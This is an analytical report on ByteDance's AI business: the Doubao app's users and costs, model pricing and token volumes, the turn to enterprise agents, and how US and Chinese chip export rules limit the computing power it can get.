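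Qwen's monthly users jumped from 72 million in January to 322 million in February, by Xsignal's count, then fell back to between 170 and 190 million. Doubao's app and website together had nearly 60% more users in June than in January, and had stayed at around 500 million since March. Yicai Global's conclusion that the holiday traffic disappeared almost as fast as it came fits Qwen but not Doubao, which kept its new users. The gala may have brought them in, but something about the product, or the habit of using it, must have made them stay. Doubao had also been first for months before the broadcast, so the campaign enlarged an existing lead.

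ByteDance has no such lead abroad. Dola passed 10 million daily users by the end of 2025, and 36Kr reports a target of 30 million for the end of 2026, mostly in smaller markets where ChatGPT is less dominant. The app ran on models from OpenAI and Google for its first two and a half years, and ByteDance began replacing them with Seed's in February 2026.

### The price war of May 2024

ByteDance also sells the models behind Doubao to other companies through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. On 15 May 2024, Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, announced a price of 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens for the main Doubao model, which he said was 99.3% below the industry's usual rate. At that price, one yuan bought 1.25 million tokens, or about two million Chinese characters. That is roughly three times the length of *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, a very long classic novel.

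The price covered only input, the text a customer sends to the model. Output cost 0.002 yuan per thousand tokens, two and a half times as much. A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output still cost less than 0.002 yuan.

Tan publicly gave two reasons for the low price. The first was that companies were still finding out what the models were good for, and because most trials would fail, a low price would let them try more ideas. The second was that better engineering, such as spreading work across many machines, had cut ByteDance's costs. He added that a business that serves companies can't survive by selling at a loss to gain revenue, but ByteDance has not published the margins that would show whether its prices were profitable. ByteDance probably also wanted to win customers before they settled with Alibaba, though this is an inference.

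DeepSeek had started the cuts earlier that month with an input price of 0.001 yuan per thousand tokens. On 21 May Alibaba cut the input price of its Qwen-Long model from 0.02 yuan to 0.0005, below ByteDance's. Within hours Baidu made its ERNIE Speed and ERNIE Lite models free. Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek followed with free models the next day. The free models were small, and flagships such as Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 still cost money, so the companies were partly competing for publicity.

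ByteDance's top models have since become more expensive. Doubao 2.1 Pro, released in June 2026, costs 6 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens, according to Securities Times' *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). One yuan now buys about 167,000 input tokens for the best model, down from 1.25 million in 2024. The newer model is far more capable, and Tan says it costs customers nearly 80% less than Anthropic's leading models.

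The actual cost also depends on how much of the input is repeated. Text that the model has processed recently costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens, and an agent on a long task resends much of the same text at every step. Zhang Yaqi reports in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线* that coding and agent work costs an average of 1.96 yuan per million tokens. A mix of 89% repeated input, 10% new input and 1% output would give almost exactly that figure.

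### What the token count measures

ByteDance's preferred measure of success is the number of tokens its models handle each day. Li Yutong (2026), in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro*, reports Tan's figures of 120 billion in May 2024 and more than 180 trillion in June 2026. The volume rose 1,500-fold over that period, doubling about every two and a half months, and grew more than tenfold in the last year.

People chatting with Doubao can't account for most of the 180 trillion tokens used each day. If 200 million daily users accounted for all of them, each would be using 900,000 tokens a day in two or three short visits. Agents and video generation use far more tokens than conversation, and ByteDance's other products also run on the models. Tokens measure computing work, so the count rises whether a customer pays full price, a discounted price or nothing, and every token uses some of ByteDance's computing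 time.

Outside customers seem to account for a small part of ByteDance's token total. Securities Times reports that models on China's public clouds handled 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, and that Volcano Engine had 49.5% of them, which is about 960 trillion for the year or 2.6 trillion a day. If ByteDance's own daily total grew more than tenfold from June 2025 to reach 180 trillion, it was somewhat under 18 trillion that June. If June was a typical month, the public-cloud count covers about a seventh of ByteDance's announced total. The rest is presumably the company's own use, though the two counts may also define a call differently.

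The 49.5% that Zhang Yaqi calls a market share is a share of tokens sold. ByteDance leads by that measure, but its tokens are often cheap. The research firm Omdia ranked Alibaba first by revenue from all kinds of AI cloud services in the first half of 2025, with 35.8% to Volcano Engine's 14.8%. That revenue includes renting out computers for AI work, a business Alibaba has been in for much longer. Neither measure shows which company makes a profit from AI.

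### Whether the app pays

The free app loses money on its own. LatePost reported in June 2026, according to Phoenix Tech's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026), that Doubao took in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, so that is less than half a fen per user. Computing reportedly costs tens of millions of yuan a day. If it costs 30 million, or 15 fen per user, the app would lose nearly 11 billion yuan a year (about $1.6 billion), which ByteDance could cover with around 4% of its 2025 profit.

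These figures come from leaks, but they seem realistic when compared with a competitor's accounts. Tencent disclosed that five new AI products, including Yuanbao, reduced its operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. That is nearly 100 million yuan a day, although it includes the New Year giveaway and probably much of the cost of developing the models.

Social networks could grow first and sell advertising later because each extra user cost them almost nothing. Doubao costs more to run as its audience grows, because every answer uses computing power. One of 36Kr's sources said that ByteDance decided to charge partly to slow Doubao's growth.

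ByteDance launched the paid version on 24 June 2026. Phoenix Finance's *一年6000块的豆包，凭什么让用户掏钱？* (2026) sets out three monthly plans:

- **68 yuan** buys the 2.1 Pro model and at least five times the free allowance for office tasks and expert mode. Verified university students can pay 38 yuan for up to six months.
- **200 yuan** buys four times the allowance of the 68-yuan plan.
- **500 yuan** buys ten times that allowance, so the heaviest users get no better rate than those on the middle plan.

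Free users keep the lighter 2.1 Turbo model, and ByteDance promises that basic functions will stay free. Phoenix Finance doubts the promise is worth much, because ByteDance decides what counts as basic and could give new features to subscribers first.

News of the charges got out in May, and Doubao's monthly users fell by 6.1 million that month, a rare decline. The number reached a record in June, so the prospect of a paid version drove few people away for long. TMTPost interviewed some of the first subscribers. A blogger found the paid version faster and more accurate at collecting competitors' articles, but said a few spreadsheets used up her allowance and left her waiting hours. A chemistry teacher liked the virtual experiments it designed for him but still found 68 yuan expensive. An online seller on the 200-yuan plan estimated that it earned her at least 2,000 yuan a month. Three people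 are too few to represent hundreds of millions of users, but their accounts fit the expectation that people who can earn money from the output mind the price least.

ByteDance had not disclosed how many people subscribed when TMTPost published the interviews in July. Morgan Stanley estimated revenue of between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year, assuming that 0.3% to 3% of monthly users pay. Both ends imply about 54 yuan a month per subscriber, less than the cheapest full-price plan. The top of the range is about 28 million yuan a day, close to the 30 million assumed above for computing, but subscribers would raise that cost by using the more expensive model heavily. Baidu had earlier tried charging for a better version of its chatbot in China, at 59.9 yuan a month from November 2023, but gave up in April 2025.

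ByteDance puts its sales of models to companies at an annual rate of about $4 billion, or some 27 billion yuan, more than seventy times what the app was reportedly earning. As a rough check, if outside customers still account for a seventh of the 180 trillion daily tokens, they pay a little under 3 yuan per million, which is plausible at current prices. But the $4 billion is revenue, and it has to cover chips, electricity and research. No one outside the company knows whether anything is left over.

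### The turn to business customers

The sales figures help explain why ByteDance reorganised its AI business on 30 July 2026. It merged the Doubao and Feishu product teams, and combined Feishu's sales and marketing staff with Volcano Engine's in a unit called the Creativity Service Platform. TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) says the unit sells and supports both models and office software. The change enlarged the role of Tan Dai, who had sold cloud services and models but not Feishu.

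Doubao Work, a separate product built around an agent, followed on 25 August. The agent uses other software and, with the user's permission, operates the computer. In December ByteDance opened a version with shared "AI coworkers" to businesses. Each has a name, a department and a manager in Feishu, and joins the organisation through an approval process. According to TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026), they can send company emails, handle approvals and, if authorised, update customer and factory records. ByteDance says more than 1,000 companies have connected to the service.

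Liang explained the strategy publicly at a Feishu event on 15 September. He said agents had become good enough to use and now needed close integration with the models and with collaboration software. Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* also reports his view that AI is the fourth great peak in computing in 50 years, after the personal computer, the web and the mobile phone. Sun (2026), in *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*, quotes him as telling employees in January that selling models was Volcano Engine's fastest-growing business, and that only a company good at both consumer assistants and business sales could build fully rounded models. The app's losses would also be a sufficient reason for the strategy, but he did not mention them in either account.

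Zhang Fa'en, chief scientist at the business software company AInnovation, told Yicai that Chinese companies are not yet used to paying for software subscriptions, and that AI must fit a firm's processes before it saves money. A source at Doubao told 36Kr that many suppliers were already in the market, so a latecomer would have to spend more to win each customer.

The first results are nevertheless strong. On 18 November ByteDance announced that Doubao Work had passed 8 million daily users and that annual recurring revenue from business customers had passed 2 billion yuan, as Lü Qian (2026) reports in *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*. This revenue equals about 5.5 million yuan a day, over five times the consumer app's reported income in June. However, recurring revenue is a projection from current contracts, and three months is too short to know how many customers will renew.

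ByteDance has not abandoned the consumer app. LatePost reported in September that the company was halving the team of about 50 behind Doubao's ordinary chat (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU*, 2026). Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, denied the report the next day (TechNode, *Doubao says reports of mass layoffs in its general-session team are inaccurate*, 2026). In November the Doubao team began an invitation-only test of a separate personal assistant, Xiaodou (TechNode, *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant*, 2026).

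Doubao now also offers models from Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek, which use up a customer's allowance at different rates. Several of ByteDance's own departments no longer have this choice of models. Offering outside models makes sense if Seed's models are behind on some tasks, because a customer who wants Moonshot's Kimi can use it without leaving Doubao. ByteDance hasn't said how many customers do this.

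## Where does ByteDance get its computing power, and who can cut it off?

ByteDance needs computing power to train Seed's models and to answer Doubao's users, and two governments can interrupt the supply. The US government controls sales of chips from the American company Nvidia, the usual choice for training large models, and since November 2026 it has also placed restrictions on renting them to Chinese companies. The Chinese government decides which foreign chips may enter China and wants ByteDance to buy Chinese ones. ByteDance has several Chinese suppliers and is designing its own chip, but it has not shown that it could train its largest models without Nvidia's chips.

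### What ByteDance spends

ByteDance does not publish its capital spending, the money it puts into long-lived assets such as chips, servers and data centres. The 2024 figure below is an estimate by the Chinese brokerage Zheshang Securities. The 2025 figure and the first plan for 2026 come from the Financial Times, which cited two people familiar with the company's plans, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *TikTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025). Reuters could not immediately verify that plan (Shah, 2025, *ByteDance plans to spend $23 billion towards AI infrastructure in 2026*). On 9 May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported a higher plan, also citing two unnamed people. Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported a much larger sum, citing unnamed people.

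| Period | Capital spending | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 80 billion yuan | brokerage's estimate |
| 2025 | about 150 billion yuan | unnamed sources |
| 2026, plan of December 2025 | 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) | unnamed sources |
| 2026, plan of early May | over 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) | unnamed sources |
| 2026, under discussion in late May | up to $70 billion | unnamed sources |

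One of Feng's sources attributed the increase of at least 25% to ByteDance's growing commitment to AI and the rising price of memory chips. Some of the extra money therefore covers higher prices for the same servers. Bloomberg's figure is more than three times the 150 billion yuan reported for 2025, yet Bloomberg describes it only as more than double the previous year's spending. Its sources may have used a higher total for 2025, perhaps one that covered more than AI. It is not publicly known whether ByteDance approved the larger sum.

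The May plan equals about 70% of the $42 billion ByteDance reportedly earned in 2025, or 60% of the roughly $50 billion Bloomberg gives. Spending $70 billion, the largest sum ByteDance discussed, would exceed either figure. Profit falls more slowly than cash, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is in use. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). That is about seven times ByteDance's May plan and three times the $70 billion.

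### Nvidia chips inside China

The US government has barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China since October 2022, so Nvidia designed weaker ones for the Chinese market. Omdia estimated that ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including the H20, one of the weaker models. In April 2025 the government blocked H20 sales by requiring a licence, then allowed them again in July.

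By then Beijing had begun to object. The Financial Times reported that September that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November The Information reported that regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres.

The H200, a much stronger chip, has met the same two obstacles. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China and began judging them case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, the conditions include enough supply left for American buyers, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on customers and on remote use. But as of May, Beijing had still not let Chinese companies import the chip, Feng reported.

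ByteDance's planned H200 order was small anyway. The Standard's *ByteDance plans to spend 160 b yuan towards AI infrastructure in 2026* reports that it would buy 20,000 of the chips at about $20,000 each if both governments agreed. That is $400 million, or about 3% of its 85 billion yuan budget for AI processors. The order looks like a trial, and most of the budget was clearly meant for something else.

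### Renting abroad

ByteDance could get around the export rules by using chips kept outside China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy chips that ByteDance could not bring into China, then rent them over the internet to engineers in Beijing.

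Since November 2023, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary, even one outside China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the rule was still in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Existing "bona fide" data centres could keep using their chips until further notice, but Holland & Knight (2026) point out that the bureau did not define "bona fide".

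That explains the structure of ByteDance's largest known rental. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, planned to install 500 Nvidia systems in Malaysia for ByteDance, each with 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 36,000. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan from unnamed sources, and Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts its cost at about $2.5 billion, six times the proposed H200 order. Aolani would own and operate the machines, but it had only about $100 million of hardware at the time, and it is not clear who would pay for the rest. ByteDance was also considering more than 7,000 Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

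Aolani had been leasing servers with an older Nvidia chip, the H100, to ByteDance since February 2025. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that Nvidia considered such arrangements legal and that Aolani said its customers had no claim on the chips.

Other evidence suggests that ByteDance rents on a very large scale. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다* (Hwang, 2026) reports that DayOne, a Singapore data-centre company, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, which Reuters presumed to be ByteDance. ByteDance is also building abroad, with a $25 billion project in Thailand and a $1.2 billion data centre in Finland, according to The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion*. If rent does not count as capital spending, the totals in the table understate what ByteDance pays for computing.

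### The November 2026 rule

The US government closed much of this route on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect without the usual prior public comment period. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing its machines between linked buildings.

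The unit is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. By Nvidia's specifications, a Blackwell B200 performs roughly 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 36,000. About 333 of these chips, or fewer than five of the 500 systems planned for Malaysia, reach the threshold. The whole cluster would total more than a hundred times the threshold. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero is therefore right to say in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (2026) that the limit covers almost any AI data centre.

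The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The commerce secretary judged these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). This part of the rule covers ByteDance's projects in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. It does not cover Finland, but the restriction on serving Chinese customers applies there too.

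According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the licence requirement for data centres does not cover commercial recommender systems, including those of social media companies. This exemption suits ByteDance because TikTok can keep using rented Nvidia chips to choose videos, while an AI start-up such as Moonshot has no comparable business to exempt. But the same chips can also train a language model, and a data-centre operator may struggle to tell which job its customer is running.

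The position of chips already in place is less certain. Operators that served Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions would affect the operator's future shipments, which matter a great deal to a company that hopes to keep growing. On 1 December, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported that Nvidia had told partners in the region of a temporary halt to shipments.

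Seed may still be pre-training its reported 10-trillion-parameter model when the deadline arrives in February. ByteDance has not said where it is training the model. If the work depends on rented chips in Southeast Asia, an operator that fails to get a licence might have to choose between finishing the training run and keeping its supply from Nvidia.

### Chinese suppliers and ByteDance's own chip

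ByteDance's long-standing Chinese suppliers are Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group, and Cambricon, which specialises in AI chips. According to Feng, ByteDance raised the share of its 2026 budget that goes to Chinese chips, partly to reduce political risk and partly to satisfy Beijing. It has also turned to smaller makers. Liu (2026) cites two people who said that ByteDance had quietly bought tens of thousands of processors from Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai company, at a favourable price. It was also in talks with others. Analysts place Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame in the same tier as Iluvatar.

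ByteDance has been working on its own chip for at least two years. Reuters reported in June 2024 that it was designing an AI processor with the American company Broadcom, and that Taiwan's TSMC would manufacture it. In February 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance was in talks with Samsung to make a chip for running AI models, with at least 100,000 planned for that year. ByteDance said the information about the project was inaccurate. By July the American chip designer Qualcomm was helping ByteDance find manufacturing capacity, and ByteDance wanted the processor within months, according to *ByteDance is quietly building its own chip to escape Nvidia's grip entirely* (Udinmwen, 2026). ByteDance has not publicly confirmed a manufacturer or a date.

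Both plans depend on factories that ByteDance does not control. Few companies can make advanced chips, and US rules presume that an advanced chip from a Chinese designer is a restricted AI chip unless someone shows otherwise. The November rule removed some ways to show this. TSMC then suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and generally steered them towards 28- and 40-nanometre processes, which are more than a decade old. Reuters gives this account in *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), carried by AsiaOne, but does not say whether ByteDance's chip was among the suspended orders. Samsung is under the same restrictions.

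The alternative is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which has had trouble expanding its output. If ByteDance moved its design there, it would compete for manufacturing capacity with the Chinese companies that already sell it chips. Its own chip might then add little to China's total chip supply, though it could still be cheaper or better suited to Doubao.

Packaging is another bottleneck. A finished processor sits on a substrate, a small layered board that connects the silicon to the rest of the computer. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that ByteDance, Huawei's chip division and others are competing for a short supply of substrates. ByteDance is reportedly preparing to spend 100 billion yuan a year on them by 2030, which would be half of its capital budget under the May 2026 plan. Either ByteDance expects to make chips on an enormous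 scale or the figure covers more than substrates.

### Running a model and training one

Chinese chips are easier to use for running a model than for training one, because a small group of chips can answer a question put to Doubao without waiting for the rest of the data centre. ByteDance can send some requests to Huawei's chips and others to Nvidia's, and few users notice if one machine fails.

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model. Each processes part of the data, and they must combine their results before the next step can begin, so a slow connection or one faulty chip can hold up all the others. The software also has to divide the work efficiently, and engineers have spent many years refining such software for Nvidia's chips.

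ByteDance can still help Seed by running Doubao on Chinese chips. This frees Nvidia chips, which can be used for training if they are in the right place and connected to enough others. A processor designed only to run models would help for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese chips can do the harder job too. Zhu Wenjia said in his speech of 3 December that Seed had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models, released openly in 2025, on Chinese chips. Pre-training is the part of the process that needs the most chips working together. Zhu said the experience would help with larger runs on the next generation of Chinese hardware.

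Zhu did not name the chipmaker, the number of chips, or how long the work took compared with using Nvidia's hardware. The models are also fairly small. Seed-OSS has 36 billion parameters and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, whereas the leading laboratories may use nearly 200 trillion. Seed's next model may have almost 300 times as many parameters, although very large models usually use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Seed-OSS shows that ByteDance can complete a training run on Chinese chips, but a run many times larger needs more chips to stay synchronized for longer. Zhu said only that Chinese chips "may" provide key support for large-scale training in the future.

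### Doing more with each chip

ByteDance can partly make up for a shortage of chips by using the ones it has more efficiently. Engineers measure this as utilisation, the number of useful calculations a system performs each second divided by the most its hardware could perform. Utilisation falls when chips have to wait for data, for other chips, or for someone to replace a broken machine.

Suppose that a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the run takes 100 days at 40% utilisation. The numbers are hypothetical:

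- The hardware's maximum is 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second.
- At 40% utilisation, the chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and finish in 100 days.
- At 55%, they do 5.5 × 10¹⁸ and finish in 100 × 40/55 = 72.7 days, which is about 27% sooner.

The improvement is equivalent to adding 3,750 chips at the old rate. ByteDance achieved a very similar gain with MegaScale, a training system it built in 2023. Its 2024 paper *MegaScale* reports 55.2% utilisation when training a 175-billion-parameter model on 12,288 Nvidia chips, 1.34 times the rate of a widely used open-source system. Much of the gain came from letting chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. The system also found faults and restarted work automatically, more than 100 times in one production run of several weeks.

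MegaScale has two successors. MegaScale-MoE, from 2025, is for "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and MegaScale-Omni, from 2026, is for models that handle images and sound as well as text. Zhu also described a change to model design called Hyper-Connections, which widens the path along which information travels between a model's layers. He said it let mixture-of-experts models learn 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek later developed the idea further for its V4 model.

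Efficiency can only partly make up for lost chips, however. If the company in the example lost half its chips, raising utilisation from 40% to 55% would bring it back to only 69% of its original speed. ByteDance has had MegaScale since 2023, so it can't count the same gain again. The 55% was also measured on Nvidia's hardware, and it's unclear how much of that efficiency would carry over to Huawei's or Cambricon's.

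### The 2027 budget

On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Two of the sources said that ByteDance would spend more on its own chips while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon. ByteDance did not respond to a request for comment.

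Losing Nvidia is already hurting smaller companies. Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, is behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot has warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. ByteDance has more money and more suppliers than either, but money is of limited use while Chinese factories cannot meet demand. Three of Reuters' sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow.

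ByteDance has not decided how much of its budget to move, because it is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its own. The bureau is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and it has yet to show how readily it will license data centres that serve Chinese companies.
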